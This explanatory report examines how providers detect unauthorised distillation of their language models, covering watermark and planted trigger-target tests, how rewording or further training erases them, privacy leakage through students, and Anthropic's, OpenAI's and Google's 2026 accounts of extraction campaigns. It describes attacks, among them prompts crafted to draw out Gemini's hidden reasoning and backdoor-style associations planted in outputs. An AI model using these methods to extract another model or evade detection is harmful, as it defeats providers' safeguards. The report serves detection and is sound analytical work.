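The p-value is the chance that a model not trained on answers marked with the key would score as high as the suspect or higher. The chance that the suspect was not trained on those answers is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many of the models under test were.

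Xu and colleagues also change how the teacher writes, using a proxy student as antidistillation sampling does. Their method favours the green tokens that the proxy already considers likely, because a student is more apt to absorb those. The adjustment to token t's score is proportional to

Δₜ = qₜ × (1 − L) if t is green, and Δₜ = qₜ × (0 − L) if it is not

Here qₜ is the proxy's probability for the token and L is its total probability for green tokens. If the proxy gives three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third are green, L is 0.7 and the adjustments are 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03. An ordinary watermark would give the first and third tokens equal bonuses. On school mathematics, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, this method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary watermark.

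A provider can also plant an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target in the teacher's reasoning, then give the suspect model the trigger and check for the target. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a model inserts the association when it rewrites the reasoning. The test needed few questions and had essentially no false alarms, presumably because an unrelated model would be unlikely to connect the trigger with the target. By contrast, Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor rarely passed through text alone, because its trigger was missing from the students' training data.

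### Ranking the real key among decoys

Counting favoured tokens works badly when the watermark depends on the last three tokens, because the test can only count places where the suspect repeats a sequence the teacher has used. Chang and colleagues built a test that does not need exact repeats:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions on one subject.
2. Have the teacher answer other questions on that subject under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it never used in service.
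3. For each set of answers, compute how the parameters of a small fixed model would have to move to make that text more likely. This gives one direction per set.
4. Remove the parts of these directions that 43 ordinary models have in common, which reflect the subject and the format.
5. Measure how closely the suspect's direction matches each key's, and rank the real key among the 1,000.

The p-value is (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000. If the real key scores highest, p is 0.001, and if seven decoys score higher, p is 0.008. For a model that was not trained on the other model's answers, the real key is no different from a decoy, so it is equally likely to land at any rank.

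Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, starting from 24 different models, on a watermarked teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older counting test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the missed students had learned little mathematics, and Chang and colleagues conclude that a copier can escape detection only by giving up the skill it wanted. But students built on the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 87% of the school problems, and the test detected only 24% of those students with the three-token watermark.

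### What weakens a planted signal

Chang and colleagues altered the teacher's answers before training, or the student afterwards, and then tested for the three-token watermark. The next table gives the share of students the test caught at a 1% false positive rate, in groups of 10 to 100 students.

| Change | Students detected |
|---|---|
| None | 95–100% |
| Student stored at lower numerical precision (8 bits) | 99% |
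| Smallest 10% of the student's weights removed | 94% |
| Further reinforcement learning | 93–100% |
| Teacher's answers sampled at temperature 0.5 | 51% |
| Further training on mathematics in eight languages | 4% |
| Further training on code and science reasoning | 1% |
| Teacher's reasoning lightly reworded before training | 70% |
| Teacher's reasoning moderately or heavily reworded | 0% |

Student models trained on reworded reasoning scored above 77% on school mathematics, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals. Further training on code and science also made the students slightly better at school mathematics. A company building a competitive model would do such training anyway, so it could remove the watermark unintentionally.

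Detection also depends on the share of training examples that came from the watermarked teacher. The test did no better than chance when that share was 10% or less, and it detected over 90% of students once the share reached 75%. The provider must also guess what kind of questions the student was trained on. For students distilled on one collection of mathematics problems, the detection rate was 83% with questions from that collection, 10% with easier school problems and 4% with programming questions. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the suspect model was not trained on the teacher's answers.

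Access to the student's weights helps most when the tester also has the exact answers the student trained on, which a provider would seldom have. With those answers, a test that used the weights still caught 95% of students after the further training on code and science. On other questions, its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 points.

### Comparing a suspect with models of known origin

A provider that planted no marker can still test whether a suspect model behaves more like a student of its model than like an independent one. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, did this by building examples of both. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and every suspect started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained 50 stand-ins on the teacher's reasoning for a set of questions, and another 50 on the questions' reference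 answers, without using the teacher.

They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token. For each question i, they fitted one bell curve to the scores of the distilled stand-ins and another to those of the independent ones, and compared the suspect's score with both:

λᵢ = log (likelihood of the suspect's score among distilled models / its likelihood among independent models)

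Suppose the distilled stand-ins average −0.5 on a question, the independent ones average −0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.3. A suspect that scores −0.6 gets λ = 0.17, so its score is only about 1.2 times as likely for a distilled model as for an independent one. If 500 questions each gave the same λ, the total would be 83, which is overwhelming evidence of distillation. In the experiment, a single question ranked a distilled model above an independent one only 67% of the time, but the total over 500 questions separated them perfectly.

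Chen and Du report detecting every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. With 50 independent stand-in models, the p-value cannot go below (1 + 0) / (50 + 1) = 0.0196. To reach a p-value of 0.001, a provider would have to train about a thousand stand-ins, which would be expensive for a large model.

Rewording also weakened this evidence, especially when a different model did it, but the test still flagged every suspect at the 0.05 level. The test held up better than the watermark, probably because a reworded solution still follows the teacher's steps.

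However, the auditor must have questions that the suspect trained on, and Chen and Du suppose that the provider finds them in its logs. The provider would first have to identify the copier's accounts, which the traffic experiments showed to be hard. The stand-ins must also share the suspect's training procedure. Every innocent model in the experiment had learned from reference answers, so the experiment did not test the harder case of an innocent company that trained on another chatbot's reasoning, which might resemble the teacher's much more closely.

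Other tests check whether someone built a model from another model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that caught between 54% and 100% of such derivatives, depending on the original model, with 3% false positives. A model can be built from one model's weights and trained on another's answers, as when DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers. A company accused of copying a closed model never had its weights, so a test for reused weights cannot settle the accusation.

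### How an innocent model can fail a test

As with flagged traffic, most accusations can be wrong when few of the tested models were trained on the provider's answers. If 10 of 1,000 were, Chang and colleagues' test for the three-token watermark, at a 1% false positive rate, would flag six or seven of them and about ten of the other 990.

The false positive rate also varies by key. Chang and colleagues tried every key on the 43 ordinary models, each at three temperatures, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of cases. The typical key flagged 4.3%. The worst key flagged between 23% and 26%, about twice what chance alone would produce for the worst of 1,000 keys with a true rate of 5%. A provider can guard against this by testing its real key on models it knows were not trained on its answers.

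That precaution works only if the accuser is honest. One of 1,000 ranked keys always comes first, so an accuser who picked the "real" key after seeing the ranking could report p = 0.001 against any model. The p-value is meaningful only if the provider fixed its key before the test and can prove it, for example by depositing the key with a third party.

Tests can also misidentify a model because of the earlier turns in a conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied resellers that secretly swap an expensive model for a cheap one partway through a conversation. The cheap model picked up the style of the earlier turns. A classifier recognised DeepSeek as an impostor 97% of the time when DeepSeek had answered from the start, but 72% of the time when it took over from Claude Sonnet. Tian also used a version of the MMD statistic from the traffic detectors to check whether long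 conversations came from the model that was supposed to be answering. When the reference answers came from fresh conversations, the test wrongly rejected all nine genuine models. A fair comparison between a suspect and a teacher therefore requires at least the same prompts and the same conversation history.

Even then, similarity needs a baseline. In January 2025, Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, asked a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. Ten models from other companies scored between 3.6 and 4.2, and an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.2. Lee and colleagues took a higher score as a sign of more distillation, and showed that training a small Qwen model on the comparison data raised its score. But a high score doesn't by itself show distillation, because nobody knows what a model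 with no exposure to GPT-4o's answers would score, and competent answers to the same mathematics problem will be alike whoever wrote them.

Many developers also train on text from the web, where people have posted chatbot answers since 2022, including some of the conversations that Gudibande and colleagues collected. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this kind of accidental exposure. They used adversarial prompts to get models to claim that another company had made them. Base models, which have learned from general text but have not yet been trained as assistants, did so more often than finished ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B made such claims in 29% of attempts and the finished version in 8%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as more distillation in base models. A simpler explanation is that the base models had read a lot of text by or about ChatGPT and that later training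 taught them their own names.

A model's own account of its origin is weak evidence. Tian found that a recent DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and that a reseller's instruction could make every model tested claim to be a different one. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training (2024)* also records DeepSeek-V3 calling itself ChatGPT. Training on OpenAI's answers would be expected to produce this, but so would training on a large sample of the web.

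### The 74.2% claim about DeepSeek

The best-known style match is the claim that 74.2% of texts written by DeepSeek's R1 resemble OpenAI's. Copyleaks (2025), a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, announced the figure on 3 March 2025 and said it indicated "a possible reliance on OpenAI's model". In the same release, the company suggested that DeepSeek might have misled the market and contributed to Nvidia's loss of $593 billion in value in one day.

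*Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025), a paper by three Copyleaks researchers, describes three classifiers trained to sort English texts into four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI. The system names a family only when all three classifiers agree. On 200,000 test texts from those four families, it wrongly assigned texts to a given family 0.04% of the time.

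That error rate measures how often the system confuses the four model families it was trained to recognize, so it does not apply to DeepSeek's R1, which belongs to none of them. The strength of the accusation depends on how often the system would attribute text to OpenAI when it came from an unfamiliar model that had never been trained on OpenAI's answers. Measuring that would take many such models with known training histories.

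Bitton and colleagues also tested other unfamiliar models on the same 13,000 prompts. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4 and on all of those from Grok-1, so the system does not simply attribute every unfamiliar model's text to OpenAI. But Copyleaks was wrong to say that the Phi-4 result confirmed the model's "independent training", because Microsoft has described GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher. Lee and colleagues also found that Phi-4's answers overlapped more with GPT-4o's in two-word sequences than did those of any other company's model, including DeepSeek-V3. The system evidently missed a model that had learned from OpenAI, so its match between R1 and OpenAI may depend on something other than how much a model learned from OpenAI's text.

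In *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025) had five models classify short texts and found DeepSeek's outputs most similar to Gemini's and Claude's. This does not refute Copyleaks's finding, because the study did not compare prose style. But it does mean that the model DeepSeek most resembles depends on what one measures.

If the resemblance to OpenAI is real, DeepSeek could have acquired it by querying OpenAI's models, by training on ChatGPT answers that other people had published, or by training on the outputs of a third model that had learned from ChatGPT. It could also have arrived at a similar style independently. One source of Copyleaks' test prompts was alpaca-gpt4, a public dataset of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. A developer who trained on that dataset would have used OpenAI's answers to some of the test questions without opening an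 OpenAI account. A style match supports one of these explanations over another only if the match is more likely under that explanation. The same answers leave the same style however a developer obtained them, so a match cannot show whether DeepSeek queried OpenAI's models for those answers or found them already published.

Shai Nisan, Copyleaks' head of data science, was more careful than some news outlets. Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT* quotes Nisan as saying that the similarity "doesn't definitively prove" that DeepSeek is a derivative, whereas Digital Journal reported that "yes", R1 had trained on OpenAI's model.

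A watermark would be much better evidence than style, because a model trained independently would be unlikely to show the pattern of word choices that a secret key produces. But even a perfect match would show only that the suspect model had learned from text the teacher wrote under that key. The same watermark could appear in a student built by an approved customer who paid for distillation, by someone using false accounts, or by a developer who had downloaded answers that users had posted. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need account records, dataset licences and the contract between the provider and whoever collected the answers.

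## Evidence on private data in distillation and extraction

Distillation raises three privacy issues that are easy to confuse. A student model may reveal whose records its teacher was trained on. Distillation can also protect those people's privacy, and some organisations use it for that purpose. A provider that searches its traffic for attempts to copy its model has to examine the traffic of customers who are not copying it.

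### What a model reveals about its training data

An attacker can sometimes get a language model to recite text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the usual way to measure this. Researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text, and count a success if it writes the other 50 exactly. Zhao and colleagues, who count such attempts as model extraction, note that average rates may look low, but that models memorise rare or oddly formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, much more readily. A provider's permission to query the model would not protect people whose phone numbers were extracted.

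Getting a model to produce a passage does not by itself prove that the model memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), researchers used the same procedure to get Llama 2 to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. A fair test of memorisation therefore needs a comparison with text the model cannot have seen.

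In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it, which doesn't require the model to recite the record. The answer can itself be sensitive. For example, membership in a dataset of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis. One strong method works like Chen and Du's test for distillation. The attacker trains many models, half with the record and half without, and checks which group's scores on the record are more like the target model's.

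### What passes to the student

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried this attack on distilled models in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. In one experiment, they trained teachers on small photographs and then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for 14,725 different photographs, so the students never saw the teachers' pictures. The attack was less accurate on students than on teachers on average, but for 5% of the photographs tested, distillation reduced its accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. On two other datasets, the corresponding figures were 5 and 4 points. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed people.

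A teacher's answers about other pictures can reveal information about a picture it trained on. For one target, a photograph of a red parrot, the attack guessed with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on it, using only the teacher's predictions for ten other images. Two of these showed birds. The rest showed red objects, which the teacher was slightly more likely to call birds if it had trained on the parrot. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) also found that students could pick up information about examples that the teacher had memorised but the students had never seen.

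A student learns about the teacher's data only through the teacher, so no attack on the student can do better than the best attack on the teacher. Reducing what the teacher leaks therefore protects the people in its training data from every student, including unauthorised ones. Jagielski and colleagues found more leakage when the student's training images included near-duplicates of the teacher's. A company distilling its own model can remove these, but an outsider would need to know the teacher's training data to do so.

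These leaks can occur whether or not the provider authorised the copying. Unauthorised copying also lets the copier run the attack on their own student model, where the provider cannot see it.

The prompts used to train the student are also at risk. Jagielski and colleagues found that even attackers who had to train their own substitute for the teacher could identify up to 1% of the student's training examples while wrongly flagging 0.1% of examples outside the training set. A business that pays for distillation and supplies its own users' questions may therefore expose those users, even when the provider has fully agreed to the distillation.

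### Language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers on 5,500 instructions with answers, then distilled them into students with six methods, using a different 5,500 instructions. They measured how often an attack on a student rated one of the teacher's training records above a record that no model had trained on. The attacks did so 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

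Few of these guesses were reliable enough to establish that someone was in the dataset. When the attacker was allowed to misidentify 5% of non-members as members, the attacks found on average only about 7% of the members from the GPT-2 students and 8% from the OPT students. Sequence-level distillation leaked the most under this stricter test, probably because the teacher sometimes reproduces its private training text and the student then trains on it. It is also the method most available to an outsider who receives only the teacher's text output.

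Those teachers had trained on a small dataset, which is easier to attack than the vast text corpus used to train a commercial model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks directly on models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, it ranked training examples above unseen examples less than 70% of the time.

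Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 pairs of teachers and students. Attacks were about equally accurate overall, but they correctly identified more members in the students and more non-members in the teachers. Cui and colleagues concluded that students protect their data less well. The same pattern would appear if the attacks simply classified more examples as members when applied to students. An attack that is right about 70% of members and 50% of non-members has the same average accuracy as one with the figures reversed, and neither extracts more information than the other.

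In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared the student with a model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher, a comparison many studies lack. They used a million web passages and the 50-token recitation test. The table shows how many passages in every 10,000 each model recited.

| Model family | Teacher | Same size as student, no teacher | Distilled student |
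|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| OLMo-2 | 890 | 40 | 9 |
| Qwen-3 | 345 | 86 | 26 |

In the Pythia family, the teacher reproduced 1,955 passages that a model trained without a teacher did not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. Almost everything the student reproduced was text that both other models had also memorised. Students trained on the teacher's written text instead of its probabilities reproduced 2.7 times as many passages of this kind, which would be about 50 of the 1,955.

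These results support the claim in *From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) that distillation reduces memorisation. But Borkar and colleagues gave the student the same passages as the teacher, so they compared two ways of training on private text and did not test an outsider who sees only the teacher's answers. Recitation is also a cruder measure than membership inference, because a model that cannot recite a patient's record may still respond to it slightly differently than to a record it was not trained on.

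Some newer methods of on-policy distillation show the teacher a reference answer, such as a doctor's confidential notes, but keep it from the student. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether the student reveals which records the teacher saw. They had 15 student models write new answers, then compared the probability the student gave each token with the highest probability given by any of eight models trained without the record. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the eight models give it at most 0.3, that is a small sign that the record was in the training data.

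Lu and colleagues' attack ranked a real training record above another record 87.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier method on each student. In the main experiments, the attacker already had the record and its reference answer, and knew the teacher, the student's starting model and the training settings. A hospital's technical partner might know all this, but a stranger probably would not. When Lu and colleagues trained the students with differential privacy, a technique explained below, the attack did little better than guessing.

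### Distillation as a protection

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, used distillation to hide individual records. Their method is called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE):

1. Split the private records into separate groups and train one teacher on each.
2. Have every teacher label an item of public data, and count the votes.
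3. Add random noise to each count and reveal only the label with the highest total.
4. Train a student on a limited number of these labels, release the student and keep the teachers secret.

The label for an item is

the class j with the largest nⱼ + Lap(1/γ)

Here nⱼ is the number of teachers that voted for class j, and Lap(1/γ) is a random number, positive or negative, with an average size of 1/γ. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy.

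Suppose ten teachers, each trained on a different hospital's records, classify a public X-ray, and eight vote "healthy" while two vote "ill". Each patient's record went to one teacher, so removing any one record could change at most one vote, leaving the count at 7 to 3, 8 to 2 or 9 to 1. If the noise has an average size of 2, the method outputs "healthy" 86%, 94% or 97% of the time, respectively. Someone who sees the label "healthy" can hardly tell which count produced it.

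The noise matters more when the vote is close. Without noise, one record could reverse a 6 to 5 vote among eleven teachers, and anyone who saw the reversal would know that the record had caused it. With noise, the record only lowers the chance of "healthy" from 62% to 38%.

Differential privacy defines this protection exactly. Adding or removing one record may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A single noisy vote has ε = 2γ, which is 1 in the X-ray example, so the limit is a factor of 2.7. The largest change in that example is in the probability of the label "ill", which rises from 2.7% when the vote is 9 to 1 to 6.2% when it is 8 to 2, a factor of about 2.3.

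Each label adds to the privacy loss, so Papernot and colleagues used much heavier noise, with an average size of 20. With that noise, ten teachers split 8 to 2 would produce the majority label only 57% of the time, so PATE needs many teachers. The student scored 98.00% on handwritten digits with ε = 2.04, and 90.66% on photographs of house numbers with ε = 8.19. These values of ε correspond to factors of about 8 and 3,600, so the formal guarantee for the house numbers is weak, although the real leakage may be far below the limit. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) improved the trade-off by using a different kind of noise and answering only when the teachers largely agreed.

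PATE's guarantee comes from the separate teachers, the noise and the limit on labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested distillation without these and found that it gave some records almost no protection. A commercial language model is usually a single teacher that answers as many questions as customers will pay for, so its students get no such guarantee, whether or not the provider agreed to the distillation. Only the teacher's owner could add one, and it would be expensive because an answer of several hundred tokens would need a separate vote on every token.

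### What monitoring costs customers

Users lose privacy when a developer inspects their queries to find copiers. This loss results from the ban on distillation, whereas leaks of training data do not. A developer that publishes its model's weights and lets anyone distil it has no queries to inspect.

In its February 2026 account of distillation attacks, Anthropic listed much of the data it examines. It compared IP addresses, payment methods, request timing and request metadata, and it says this let it trace some accounts to individual researchers. It also examines prompts, including for attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. It has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it shares "technical indicators" with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and "relevant authorities". It does not say what the indicators contain, or how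 a wrongly flagged customer can find out and object. Because the resellers it describes mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, its investigators may also read the prompts of people uninvolved in the copying.

Some detection methods are less intrusive than others. Khilar's timing test uses only the start and end times of requests, whereas the MMD detector needs the text of every query in the window.

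The best-known objection concerns a hidden check in Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, versions since 2 April 2026 tested whether people using a proxy were in China, were routing their traffic through a Chinese address or had a link to a Chinese AI laboratory. One test compared the computer's time zone with those of Shanghai and Urumqi. The program encoded the result in barely noticeable changes to the instructions it sent to the model. Ars Technica (2026) reported that a researcher who analysed the code called it a "serious breach of user trust". An Anthropic engineer replied that it was an "experiment", and by 1 July the company was removing it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026).

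A user's time zone is evidence of where they are, which matters to Anthropic because it does not sell Claude in China. But it is very weak evidence of distillation, since nearly everyone in China would have the same one. The secrecy was a separate problem. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) points out that developers who give such a tool access to their files expect some data collection, but not a hidden channel.

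Keeping customers' prompts has also caused disputes. With Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began storing all prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objected that this overrode agreements promising businesses that nothing would be kept. Anthropic's stated reason was the models' greater capabilities, not distillation. But detectors that look for patterns over time also need stored traffic. Khilar's monitor, for example, compares each account with the previous four weeks.

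Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic gave up the requirement after businesses complained. Businesses will instead hold the records on their own servers or with certain cloud companies. This shows that a provider can offer some monitoring without holding everyone's prompts itself, at least for customers large enough to run the storage. People on consumer plans did not get this choice, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

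The people most exposed may not be the provider's customers. A hospital's prompts, for example, can describe patients who have never dealt with the provider. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* treats a business customer as the controller of personal data in its prompts, meaning the party that decides how the data is used, and Anthropic as a processor acting on the customer's behalf. Searching those prompts for signs of copying serves Anthropic's own interest, which fits poorly with the role of processor.

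## What providers report from their own traffic

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that their own traffic included attempts to copy their models. They had more evidence than the researchers who tested detectors, because a provider can see where its customers connect from, how they pay and what names they give, as well as what they ask.

### Anthropic's February report

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so none of the three could have been an approved customer.

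| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task; grades for other answers; politically safe versions of sensitive questions | Coordinated timing and shared payment methods; metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
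| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often by running other programs, called "tools". Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as when and from where someone sent it.

DeepSeek sent less than 1% of the exchanges. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces grades that a developer can use as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked for the reasoning that might have led to them. That reasoning may differ from the original model's, but student models can still learn from it, as the experiments on hidden traces found. Other prompts asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted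 the answers to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

MiniMax sent about four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is good evidence that one organisation controlled the supposedly unrelated accounts. Many customers try a new model on its first day, but unrelated accounts would not usually move together.

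Anthropic lists three signs of an attack: a very large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content of the kind most valuable for training. In its example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

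A consultancy that ran thousands of spreadsheets through one prompt would also show the first two hallmarks. The third is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary customers also value coding and reasoning. As for volume, DeepSeek collected fewer answers than Google allowed in a single approved distillation job.

### About 670 exchanges per account

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 20 weeks this would be about 33 per account per week. That is about the rate in Khilar's simulated campaigns, which detectors that judged accounts one at a time almost always missed. A programmer working with an AI agent can send far more than that.

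Anthropic's case therefore depends on showing that the accounts worked together. Most of its evidence for this comes from payment methods, timing and network addresses.

Some accounts were used much more than others. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each. The other accounts, more than 23,000 of them, must have averaged about 570 or fewer. Moonshot's accounts were probably easier to notice individually, although Anthropic says their variety made them harder to recognise as a group.

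Evidence that accounts work together can also mislead, because resellers run many accounts for many customers. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Shared payment details could show that one reseller ran the accounts, but not which of its customers were copying Claude. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two groups, or whether its total of 16 million includes any of the unrelated requests.

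### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

On 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2026), reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft began an investigation.

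Most of the reported evidence concerns access. OpenAI reported seeing accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers. According to a Reuters report in The News International, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways". Most businesses that use an API write code to collect outputs, so the accusation depends on the purpose, and neither article explains how OpenAI knew it. Bloomberg's article also doesn't give the number of accounts or exchanges, so the scale it describes can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

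The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's memo accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but forbade "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities". This distinction depends on the customer's purpose and the resulting student model, neither of which OpenAI can see directly in its logs. OpenAI also complained in the memo about Chinese university laboratories, whose aims may be harder to establish than a rival company's.

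On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The report also mentions defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, but does not describe them.

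Google took the breadth of the questions as a sign of copying, while Anthropic looked for a large volume of traffic concentrated in a few areas. Either pattern can indicate copying, because a copier may want general ability or a single skill. But a provider that treats both as suspicious needs other evidence to clear an innocent customer. The requests in the campaign Google reported had a common aim, to obtain the model's hidden reasoning, and that is a better sign of copying than the range of subjects.

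The two companies also define the offence differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes model extraction as an adversary using legitimate access, so a paying customer with a genuine account can commit it. The later definition in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) requires an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" without authorisation. A small company that openly distilled Claude against Anthropic's terms would not meet that definition, but it might well meet Google's.

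Google attributed the attempts it had stopped to researchers and private companies around the world, without accusing any particular company or country. In April 2026, however, Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, also attributed the attacks reported by all three providers to Chinese firms. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI did name Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had distilled, but not until a joint advisory in September 2026, seven months after Google's report.

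### Anthropic's later disclosures

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. According to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, the letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

In September, Anthropic published a longer account covering seven Chinese companies. The company attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot over the same three months, 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million in 17 days from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. The other three companies were Xiaomi,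 SenseTime and MiniMax.

For some campaigns, Anthropic gave enough detail to repeat the division by accounts. All the averages are approximate.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
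| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million in a day | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent about 860 requests a day, and a provider could at least shortlist accounts that busy. A provider could not identify by volume an account that sends six requests a day.

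The totals measure the copying Anthropic recognised, which may differ from how much took place. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were about 80 times the total Anthropic reported for it in February. DeepSeek may have copied much more by July, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting the copying.

Exchanges are also not always used as training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and presented Claude's answers as their own models' output. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these answers for training. A company that forwards requests without saving the answers has resold Claude without permission but has not distilled it.

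Forwarded requests are hard to detect from their content because real users wrote them for ordinary reasons. Forwarding also exposes those users' data. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, entered internal code and live login credentials that went to Anthropic. Anthropic could describe this case publicly only because it had examined what the engineer wrote, so its investigation added to the exposure Moonshot had caused.

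Some copiers obtained Claude's outputs without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Those conversations would have appeared in Anthropic's traffic, but SenseTime's later training on them would not have.

### Which features the evidence concerns

The providers reported signs of all six features that might separate accepted distillation from extraction. Some signs are much stronger than others, and most have innocent explanations when taken alone.

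| Feature | What the providers reported | Who else might leave the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Terms that forbid this use; Anthropic's ban on customers in China | People who break the terms for other reasons |
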